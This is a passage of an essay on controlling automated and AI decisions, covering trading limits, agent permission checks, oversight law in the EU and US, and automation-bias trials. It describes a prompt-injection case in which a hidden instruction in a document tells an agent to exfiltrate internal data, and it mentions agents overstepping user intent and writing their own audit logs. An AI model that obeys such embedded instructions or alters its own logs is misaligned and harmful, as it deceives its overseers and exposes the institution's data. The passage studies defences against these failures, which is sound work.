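The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million. Knight ended with positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so if Knight had linked the limit to the router, trading would have stopped within about a second. A limit a hundred times higher would have stopped it in under a minute and a half.

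The rule predates Knight's loss, though people sometimes describe it as a response to it. Knight's compliance staff had assessed the firm against the rule and concluded that it complied, largely by listing the controls Knight had and confirming that they worked. That method could not reveal a missing control. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

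Firms still make such mistakes. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that supervises American brokers, lists firms that set unreasonable limits, left some types of order out of their price controls, or let an exchange set their limits. There is no public count of the bad orders that the market access rule has stopped, so the case for it rests mainly on what happened when controls were missing, and on incidents like Citigroup's, in which some controls worked and others did not.

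### What each kind of limit can stop

Permissions determine which actions a machine may take and on what. They can depend on an action's history as well as its type. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe an agent asked to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary. The document contains a hidden instruction to send out internal data. Reading the document, opening an internal file and sending an email can each be legitimate, so a check on one action at a time might allow all three. Their tool, FORGE, records what each step depended on. With one rule, it can then block any email to an outsider that depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file, even if the model does not recognise the trick.

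Spending and rate limits cap the damage from errors that nobody predicted. In *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance*, Kang, Yang and Amin (2025) imagine a payments system that refuses any transfer above $500,000. That rule alone would let an agent send nearly $5 million in ten payments of $499,000, so they add a daily limit. Citigroup's London desk needed a similar limit on the combined value of the shares in a basket.

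Approval gates send an action to a person when fixed rules can't determine whether it should go ahead. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli proposes that a weapon system should hold a high-stakes action for a set time and abandon it if no authorisation arrives, so that a slow review doesn't count as consent. This works well for a strike, where waiting usually leaves people alive, but less well for a river authority, where sluice gates might stay shut for lack of approval while the town floods.

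Logging alone does not stop an action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) separates mediation, in which a system observes and evaluates an action, from enforcement, in which it blocks, changes or reverses one. Records do improve later enforcement, because they can reveal a harmful sequence of permitted steps. FORGE, for example, could not apply its email rule without a record of what the agent had read. But the record needs to be kept where the agent cannot alter it. Li and colleagues list agents that write their own audit logs among the problems for which operating systems offer no ready defence.

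Revoking a machine's permission to act prevents further actions but does not undo those it has already taken. *Kairos* (2026) notes that an effect on an outside party becomes irreversible as soon as the agent sends it. A platform can keep changes to its own files in a staging area and discard them if a check fails, but it has to hold an email or a payment until the check passes. Someone also has to be ready to revoke permission. Knight stayed connected to the market while its engineers looked for the fault, partly because they had no clear guidance on when to disconnect.

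### Reviewers with and without a fixed block

Institutions often combine these limits by having software pick out suspicious actions for people to review. Suppose machines propose 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. A filter sends 500 actions to reviewers, including 18 of the harmful ones. The reviewers refuse 60 per cent of the harmful actions they see, so on average they stop 10.8 and approve 7.2. The other two harmful actions go ahead without review.

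Adding a fixed block that covers 12 of the 20, perhaps because they exceed a spending limit, stops all 12 before they reach a reviewer. If the filter and the reviewers catch the other eight at the same rates as before, they stop another 4.3 (90 per cent of eight, then 60 per cent of that), for a total of about 16.3.

The institution stops 16.8 harmful actions if the block covers both of the actions that the filter would have missed, and 15.6 if it covers neither. In every case the block alone stops more harmful actions than the filter and reviewers did together, so the institution would be better off on this measure even if its reviewers approved everything.

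The block may also refuse harmless actions. If it wrongly stopped 1 per cent of them, about 100 legitimate payments or prescriptions would be delayed. *Kairos* argues that a monitor that can only allow or block actions must either block some authorised ones or allow some unauthorised ones, because authorisation often depends on intentions that nobody could specify beforehand. Fixed blocks suit harm that is visible in the action itself, such as its size, speed or destination. They are less suited to harm that depends on changed circumstances, since a spending limit, for example, cannot detect that a warehouse has become a care home.

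### How often people approve an agent's requests

A refusal rate of 60 per cent may be an overestimate. The best current figures come from Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 per cent.

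Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading, though such a rate is as ambiguous as an override rate. But the company also ran a test with planted errors, for which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

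An automated check, a language model that judges each proposed command, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, including 800 that people had approved. People refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that it allowed, or 5 per cent. In this test at least, adding a human reviewer after the automated check would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

The worked example looks different at these rates:

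| Reviewers refuse | Harmful actions stopped without the block | With the block |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10.8 | 16.3 |
| 13.6% | 2.4 | 13.0 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 12.4 |

The testers were not working on their own projects, and some might have checked commands more carefully if their own work had been at risk. Anthropic also sells the product that did well. Data from real use give some support to its conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But a model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, the gap may partly reflect who used each mode and for what.

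Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, which suggests that they read the plans. But a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous, so the figure does not show that people would catch a harmful one.

The automated check also has weaknesses. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that staff examined, the software had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the check so that the agent cannot use them to win approval. This helps meet Anderson's requirement that the programs being checked cannot alter the monitor. But the check is itself a language model, and nobody can verify it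 as they could a spending limit. Anthropic has added some hard rules that the check should never waive, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

The requirement that every action pass through the check is also hard to meet when users can turn the check off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. A hospital or an army could forbid such a mode, but its staff might want one for the same reasons Claude Code users do.

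### Designs that nobody has tested

Most proposals for controlling whole platforms have much less evidence behind them than a coding agent's permission check. Palumbo and colleagues, however, built and tested theirs, FORGE. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that mixes ordinary tasks with attacks, FORGE was about as secure as an existing defence that tracks sensitive information, and agents completed substantially more of their tasks. Its guarantees depend on every action passing through the monitor and on the rules expressing what the institution wants. The tests provide little evidence of how often a hospital would write the right rules.

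Kang and colleagues propose a central "control plane" that would check every message between AI modules and apply the institution's rules. In one example, it blocks a change to a patient's blood-thinning drugs until a clinician approves it. They say their work demonstrates that engineers can build trustworthiness into such systems, but their only evidence is invented cases, and they leave empirical validation to future work. Çela (2026), in *AI-Driven Network Orchestration Under Partial Sovereignty*, calls for separating recommendation from execution in power and telecommunications networks, where outside companies may run the model or the data supply. This is sound advice, but Çela does not test it either.

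Two military proposals, neither of which reports a test, differ on where to put the limits. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano argue that approving a strike at the last moment is too late, because software has already positioned forces and ranked targets. They would build the commander's intentions into the system as constraints and weightings that shape every step. Oktenli would put the binding check outside the model, because an adversary who can influence the model's inputs may be able to make it treat a forbidden action as allowed.

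Oktenli has the better case under Anderson's requirements, because a constraint that a model weighs against other goals is closer to strong advice than to a block. But Annett and Giordano identify a kind of error that no final gate can fix. A gate can stop a bad strike or payment, but when software leaves a bleeding patient's scan at the bottom of the queue, there is no action to stop. Limiting that kind of error requires rules about the queue itself, such as a maximum wait for every scan regardless of its score.

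All these designs also depend on the people who set the limits. When markets became volatile at the start of the pandemic, Citigroup raised the threshold of a control that suspended live orders. Two years later, when the $444 billion order arrived, the firm had still not checked whether the new threshold was low enough to work.

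## Does the law treat a recommendation as a decision?

The market access rule would have applied to Knight Capital even if it had called its order router an adviser, because the rule covers any broker with direct access to a market. Advisory status matters more in laws on AI. Some of these laws base an institution's duties on who formally makes the decision, while others base them on how much the software influences the result. The European Union's leading test of influence comes from a German dispute about a credit score.

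### When a credit score is a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores people's creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined how it was calculated, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

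Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If SCHUFA was right that it had made no decision, the article did not apply to it.

The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The judges split the article into three conditions. There must be a decision, a word they read broadly enough to include calculating a score. The decision must rest solely on automated processing, which was easy to show because software produced the score. It must also affect the person significantly. On this last condition, the judges relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. They concluded that producing a score is itself the decision when the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit.

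This moves the decision from the bank to the scoring company. A bank employee may still sign the refusal, but the signature no longer determines whether Article 22 applies.

People subject to automated decisions have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The judges also explained that if only the bank's act counted as a decision, OQ would have had no way to get this information. SCHUFA could have refused to give it because it had not decided anything, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

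Scoring that meets the test is unlawful unless a contract makes it necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The judges left the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the result depended on a factual finding about how banks used the score. Such findings can be hard to make, because a bank's refusal rate does not by itself show how much influence the score had. Suppose a bank rejects 98 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have rejected 95 of them anyway because of unpaid debts, the score changed three results. If they would have rejected only 40, it changed 58. The Court did not have to address this problem, because the German court had already found that lenders drew strongly on the score.

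Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reported early in 2024 that European regulators thought the reasoning might apply beyond credit. Poland's job-centre profiles, for example, would probably have met the test, since counsellors rarely changed them. In 2025 the Court built on the ruling in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit assessment had led to a customer being refused a mobile phone contract. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data to reach the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

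These rulings came after Brexit and do not bind British courts. Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. For IPIC, the Home Office's case-prioritising tool, the main issue is therefore how well caseworkers review its recommendations. An official who accepts them unread may not be meaningfully involved. A claimant would also have to show that being pursued sooner is a significant effect, which is easier to argue when the outcome is a deportation than when it is a routine letter.

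### The EU's AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, such as medical devices. Others are intended for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing eligibility for public benefits, pricing health insurance, sorting emergency calls and estimating who may become a victim of crime.

The European Commission's *Article 6* exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", and does a limited job, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for somebody else's assessment. Software that profiles people never qualifies. The supplier makes the first judgement about whether its product qualifies, and must document that judgement and register the system.

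The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make this test of influence fairly strict. A supplier could not avoid a high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its marketing. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's account of the full draft, adds that human involvement does not by itself change a system's classification. Software that ranks cases or recommends a result may be too influential to count as preparatory. Suppliers also could not divide a system into small parts and call each one preparatory, because regulators would assess connected parts together, including AI agents that coordinate their actions. That would cover many orchestration platforms. However, the guidelines are not binding, and the Commission was taking comments on the draft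 until 23 July 2026.

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the Act covers only software that infers from its inputs how to produce an output. A tool that applies rules written entirely by people may therefore fall outside the Act, even though it can settle a decision, as Poland's fixed scoring did.

Article 14 sets out what human oversight of a high-risk system must make possible. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

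- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement where they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration and border control, areas where a false match could lead to an arrest.

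Article 14 is strong on two parts of the test for a meaningful limit, information and the power to refuse. A separate article requires the institution using the system to choose competent overseers. But Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review and does not protect overseers whose managers dislike refusals. A caseworker could have a working override button but only 20 seconds to review each file.

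Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias falls on the supplier, which controls the screen and the instructions. But the bias also depends on workload, training and accountability, which the institution controls. A supplier might therefore try to comply by adding a notice that people tend to trust computers too much, although such a warning did not protect the students in Skitka's study.

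Enforcement would also be difficult, because a regulator could seldom prove that an overseer was biased without knowing the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that suppliers may overcorrect by flagging so many doubts that overseers reject good advice. They want technical standards to reflect current research on automation bias and to hold both suppliers and institutions accountable.

None of this is in force yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect six days earlier and changed the timetable. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new dates.

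| System | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products and their safety components | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already in use and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national regulators. The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready.

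The rule for existing systems gives suppliers a reason to release products early. A health insurer's pricing tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could avoid Article 14 unless it is significantly redesigned, while an identical tool launched a month later would have to comply. Public authorities get extra time but no permanent exemption. If Spain's VioGén counts as a high-risk system, the police could have until August 2030 to make it comply.

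### Where advice gets lighter treatment

American law fully exempts some medical software from regulation because it advises. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software for health professionals is not a medical device, and so is not regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or published guidelines. It must support a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. And it must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on it.

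The first condition keeps head-scan software under FDA control even if a radiologist reads every scan. The last condition comes closer to a test of influence, but it concerns what the software is designed to allow, so a program can meet it even if the doctor never opens the sources it shows.

The FDA's 2022 guidance interpreted the exemption narrowly. It generally excluded software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options, and software for urgent decisions, partly because of automation bias. In January 2026 the agency relaxed the first exclusion, saying it would not enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software otherwise qualifies.

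A good argument for the change is that a doctor gains nothing from a list padded with treatments that would not work. But the discharge coordinator with three plans showed that a list does not guarantee a real choice, and a single recommendation gives a busy doctor even less to compare. The exemption now depends more on whether doctors actually review the basis for the advice, and a supplier does not have to show that they do.

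New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or recommends candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer must have had the software independently audited for bias within the past year, must publish a summary of the audit, and must tell candidates about the software. These duties apply only if the employer uses the software's output to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions.

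The city's rules define the phrase more narrowly than its wording suggests. It applies only when an employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

Formal weight can be a poor measure of influence. Suppose an employer weights a software score at 33 per cent, an interview at 34 per cent and experience at 33 per cent. The software's scores run from 0 to 100, but interviewers give everyone between 70 and 80, and marks for experience vary just as little. The software score can then separate two candidates by up to 33 points in the weighted total, while the other two criteria together can separate them by at most 6.7. The software largely determines the ranking, but the interview has the larger formal weight, so an employer could reasonably read the rules as not covering this tool.

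### Rules about what a decision rests on

The Medicare Advantage rule applies regardless of who made the decision. Since January 2024, insurers in the programme have had to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review any refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it.

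The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs the programme, applied this to algorithms in February 2024. Insurers may use algorithms to help make coverage decisions, but a length of stay predicted by any kind of tool cannot by itself justify ending a patient's care. The insurer must first reassess the patient's condition.

Cigna's 1.2-second signatures would not meet this standard, but the federal rule covers only Medicare Advantage, so it does not settle the whole dispute. California has had a similar law since 2025. At the health plans and insurers the state regulates, only a licensed professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary.

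The Medicare rule does little to limit the influence of predictions on when patients are reviewed. An insurer appears to comply if it uses a prediction to choose the review date and then properly reassesses the patient on that date. The rule also came too late to cover much of the conduct in the UnitedHealth litigation.

### Weapons and the software that picks targets

In military policy, the main distinction is whether a system is a weapon. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

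The directive mentions advice in its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which includes weapons that point out or rank potential targets for an operator. But the function has to belong to a weapon system, so the directive does not cover separate targeting software such as Maven, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out. It therefore covers a missile that highlights three vehicles for its operator, but not a platform that proposes a thousand targets for missiles it is not part of.

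They propose extending it to require that a named person be accountable for each engagement that used AI to generate targets, that people carefully review every such target at every stage, and that military lawyers review the software as a means or method of warfare. Reviewing every target at every stage would have the largest effect, because checking 5,000 targets a day takes 125 reviewers, and each stage would need that many. A headquarters without enough reviewers would have to propose fewer targets. A careful legislator may want that, but it would remove much of the reason for buying the software.

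The EU's AI Act would not fill the gap, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, does apply. Anna Greipl, writing in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025), notes that one of its main treaties places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". That wording covers planners as well as the officer who approves the attack. The United States has not ratified the treaty, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

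Greipl argues that lawyers should not dismiss software merely because it does not formally classify anyone as a combatant. If the software flags an unusual way of walking as a threat, a disabled civilian may become a suspect before any officer considers the person's legal status. Officers still have to apply the law, but the software has already shaped the facts they apply it to.

New international rules may not change this. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty". Experts have two years to draft them, and governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding. Diplomats usually define an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A platform whose proposals wait for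 a commander's approval would fall outside rules based on that definition, however quickly the commander approves them. States could still add a provision on targeting software, but the agreement does not require one.

### The value of a reviewer in name only

If an institution can reduce its legal duties by adding a reviewer, it has a reason to add the cheapest one. How much a reviewer reduces those duties depends on the rule.

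| Rule | What triggers it | Could a nominal reviewer avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR after SCHUFA | An automated result that plays a determining role | Not if the reviewer nearly always follows the result |
| EU AI Act | An intended use on the high-risk list, unless the software has no material influence | Not by that fact alone, under the draft guidelines |
| FDA exemption | Whether the software's design meets four conditions | Partly, since the software must permit a review but nobody must prove one happened |
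| New York City hiring law | How much the score formally counts | Often, if the reviewer's view formally counts for as much |
| Medicare Advantage rule | Any judgement of medical necessity | No |
| Directive 3000.09 | Whether the system is a weapon | Separate targeting software is outside it already |

Even a rule based on influence needs enforcement. Suppose a company makes 100,000 decisions a year and pays reviewers €40 an hour. Reviewing each case for 12 minutes costs €800,000 a year, while clicking "approve" after 15 seconds costs about €17,000. If regulators catch one such company in 20, the fine must exceed about €15.7 million for proper review to be cheaper. The AI Act's maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or, for large companies, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher. A company whose turnover is well below €500 million could therefore still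 save money by clicking "approve", though lawsuits, damage to its reputation and the cost of its own mistakes would reduce that saving.

EU data-protection authorities said in guidance they endorsed in 2018 that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. The court found that human involvement in those decisions was hardly more than symbolic.

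Defenders of the signature can reply that a court can question a named decision-maker but not a score. Lawyers can ask a physician how long she spent on a refusal, what she read and what would have happened if she had disagreed. The Uber case supports this reply, because the company had to explain what its staff had actually done and could not do so convincingly.

The reply is weaker when the named person knows little. A bank clerk who followed a SCHUFA score could truthfully testify that the score was low, but she could not explain why. She might also be blamed, as Elish's operators were. The legal scholar Ben Green makes a similar complaint about oversight rules.

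A human signature can leave the applicant worse off. If a court accepts that a human made the decision, Article 22 no longer applies, and the applicant loses the specific rights it provides to human intervention and to contest the result. The person who signed could be called as a witness, but only if the applicant goes to court.

The AI Act offers a way around this trade-off. Once its high-risk rules apply, most people significantly affected by a decision based on the output of an Annex III system will have the right to ask the institution what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right will apply even if a person made the decision. A bank will therefore have a problem if its clerk cannot answer, even if nobody has sued.

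## What makes a human refusal more than a formality?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to enable overseers to reject a machine's output, but it does not require anyone to measure how often overseers reject wrong outputs. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies that call for such oversight and finds two flaws. People mostly cannot oversee the tools as the policies expect. The policies nevertheless make faulty tools look safe, which helps vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm those tools cause.

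Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it would have to justify including one in the decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after the public had reviewed and approved its case.

One objection is that proof takes time, and some of these tools outperform people. Suppose a hospital's triage software would prevent 20 deaths a year. If a year-long trial kept it off every ward, those 20 people would die, and if the trial gave it to half the wards, about ten would. Public approval could take months more. Existing staff also make mistakes, but nobody requires them to pass a similar test.

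The delay could be shorter, because testing oversight doesn't require a year of patients. A hospital can take old cases with known outcomes, plant errors in the software's advice and count how many its doctors catch in an afternoon. If the software outperforms people but the doctors fail the test, the hospital might reasonably use the software and stop counting the doctors as a safeguard. The US Navy similarly tells pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch. The objection is stronger against public approval, which is slow and may depend on things other than the evidence.

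### Warnings and second opinions

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a way to help doctors catch errors. Its design resembled that of the earlier Pakistani trial. The 72 physicians, all trained in using AI, each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors.

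One group saw only the recommendations. The other was also shown ChatGPT's usual accuracy on standard medical tests, and a traffic light with a numerical rating for each recommendation. Three language models rated each recommendation, and their average rating determined the light's colour. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only at 100 per cent, and orange in between.

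Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Planted errors had lowered doctors' scores by 14.0 points in the earlier trial, so the cues may recover about half of that loss. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different doctors and models, and the interval runs from a tenth of the loss to nearly all of it. Because the physicians saw both cues together, the result doesn't show which one helped.

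The traffic light may work less well on a model's natural errors. The researchers deliberately put errors into the advice, so the three models were rating mistakes they might never have made themselves. Language models often make the same mistakes, as Kohli's test of nine AI judges found, and one of the three raters was GPT-5.1 itself. If all three shared an error, a doctor who had learned to trust the light would see green beside a wrong diagnosis and have less reason to check it than without the light.

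Another remedy is to change who gives an opinion first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 that compared its reasoning with theirs. Some doctors saw the AI's opinion before forming their own. The others first answered using conventional resources, such as Google and medical references, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise their answers.

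| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion second | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI's opinion helped the doctors whether they saw it first or second, but neither group scored significantly differently from the AI alone. The trial therefore provides no evidence that the doctors improved on the AI's answers. It was too small to detect a difference of less than about ten points between the two orders. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second.

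Among doctors who answered first, the AI's opinion raised the score for those decisions in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. The researchers planted no errors, so these figures do not measure how often a doctor would refuse a wrong answer.

The AI's second opinions were also less independent than they looked. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the doctor had answered first, compared with 3 per cent when the AI had. This happened even though the AI had been instructed to disregard the doctor's answer. An institution could avoid the problem by running the AI separately and showing its opinion only after the doctor has answered. The log would then also record what the doctor decided alone, which an override rate doesn't show.

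### Making people think, and telling them why

Asking for the reviewer's answer first is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think before they accept advice. Others make people wait for the advice or request it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested such features on people who used an AI to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrate in a meal and replace it.

| Share who chose the right ingredient to replace | All cases | Cases where the AI was wrong |
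|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI with a simple explanation | 56% | 8% |
| AI with a forcing function | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing people to think more than tripled the share who chose correctly. They would still have done much better on those cases without the AI. Overall, forcing people to think worked no better than giving them simple explanations, which suggests that people who caught more bad advice also rejected some good advice.

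Forcing measures do not work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three such measures failed to reduce bias in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. An institution that chooses reviewers for their speed may have hired many such people.

Explanations can likewise improve decisions without making people better at refusing bad advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and the rest saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

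| Format of the advice | Gain in accuracy over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points, could be chance | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five, with reasons | 2.5 points, could be chance | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists did best when they saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, but they followed its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. They did better partly because GPT-4 itself was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75 per cent when it only gave a diagnosis. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists.

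When the advice was wrong, people who saw a ranked list did worst. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing five possibilities makes people less likely to think of a sixth, much as the discharge coordinator compared three plans and missed a better one. This counts against the FDA's earlier preference for software that gives doctors a list instead of a single recommendation.

An explanation is most useful to a reviewer when it makes the advice easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats over-reliance as a matter of costs and benefits. In its five experiments, with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. For the engineer who suspected a faulty sensor, a direct reading from a second sensor would make checking easier. A fluent paragraph about why the line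 should come down would not, although it might make her more willing to disconnect it. (The Israeli replica study's finding that explanations reduced aversion leaves the same doubt about whether they improved checking.)

### Giving reviewers errors to find

Airport security officers face much the same problem as people who review accurate software, because almost every bag they examine is harmless. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to images of passengers' bags and notifies officers when they miss one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require this, and that airports also use it to identify officers who miss too many threats. At many European airports, those officers must retrain and pass a test before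 screening again.

Officers' scores on projected threats seem to reflect their ability to detect real ones. At one European airport, the scores predicted how well officers did when testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. About 100 projections gave a reasonably reliable score for an individual officer, provided the images were not too easy.

However, Riz à Porta and colleagues found that 34 per cent of the projected images looked artificial or showed an unrealistic scenario. An officer who learned to spot the fakes could score well and still miss a real knife. An institution that plants errors in its software's advice has the same problem, so it should copy errors the software has made.

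Suppose a pension office's software makes 10,000 recommendations a month, of which 50 are wrong. If the office planted 100 more errors each month, caseworkers would see a wrong recommendation about once in 67 cases instead of once in 200. At 12 minutes each, the planted cases would take 20 hours of staff time a month. The office would also need to make sure that approving a planted error had no effect, or the test could stop somebody's pension.

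Planted tests should include missed cases as well as wrong recommendations. A radiology department could put an old scan with a known bleed into the queue, give it a low score and time how long it takes for someone to read it. This would test the queue itself, which counting overrides cannot do.

An institution that plants errors knows the right answers, so it can also hold reviewers accountable for accuracy. In a later experiment with the simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. The Polish job centres instead made counsellors answerable for disagreeing with the machine, whether or not it was right.

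Planted errors might also offset the weak incentive to check accurate software in Aghion and Tirole's model. A supervisor loses something personally if her record shows she approved a planted error, so she can have reason to check more even though the software is just as accurate.

### Time, effort and the freedom to stop

Researchers have studied reviewers' working conditions less than the design of their screens. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls the design of the overseer's job a neglected topic. The case for the measures below is therefore based more on the failures described in earlier sections than on trials.

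Airports again provide a precedent for protected review time. The European Union limits officers to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, which also notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes under high workload. Those figures may not apply to someone reading pension files, but a similar rule could stop managers from shortening reviews whenever the queue grows.

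A minimum review time also forces an institution to decide what happens to cases that nobody has time to check. In the earlier time budget, five reviewers could check only 200 of 1,000 proposals a day. The other 800 could wait, or go ahead with a record that nobody reviewed them. Either option is better than having the reviewers approve all 1,000, which would falsely imply that they had checked each one. Waiting is safer when the proposal is to suspend a pension, but may be worse when someone needs an ambulance.

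Accepting a recommendation should take about as much effort as rejecting it. Some tools, such as Britain's IPIC, require a reason only for a rejection. An institution using such a tool could also ask officials to support an acceptance, for example by naming the document they consulted. Some officials would paste in the same answer every time, but an auditor could spot that quickly, and would have nothing to examine if officials only had to click.

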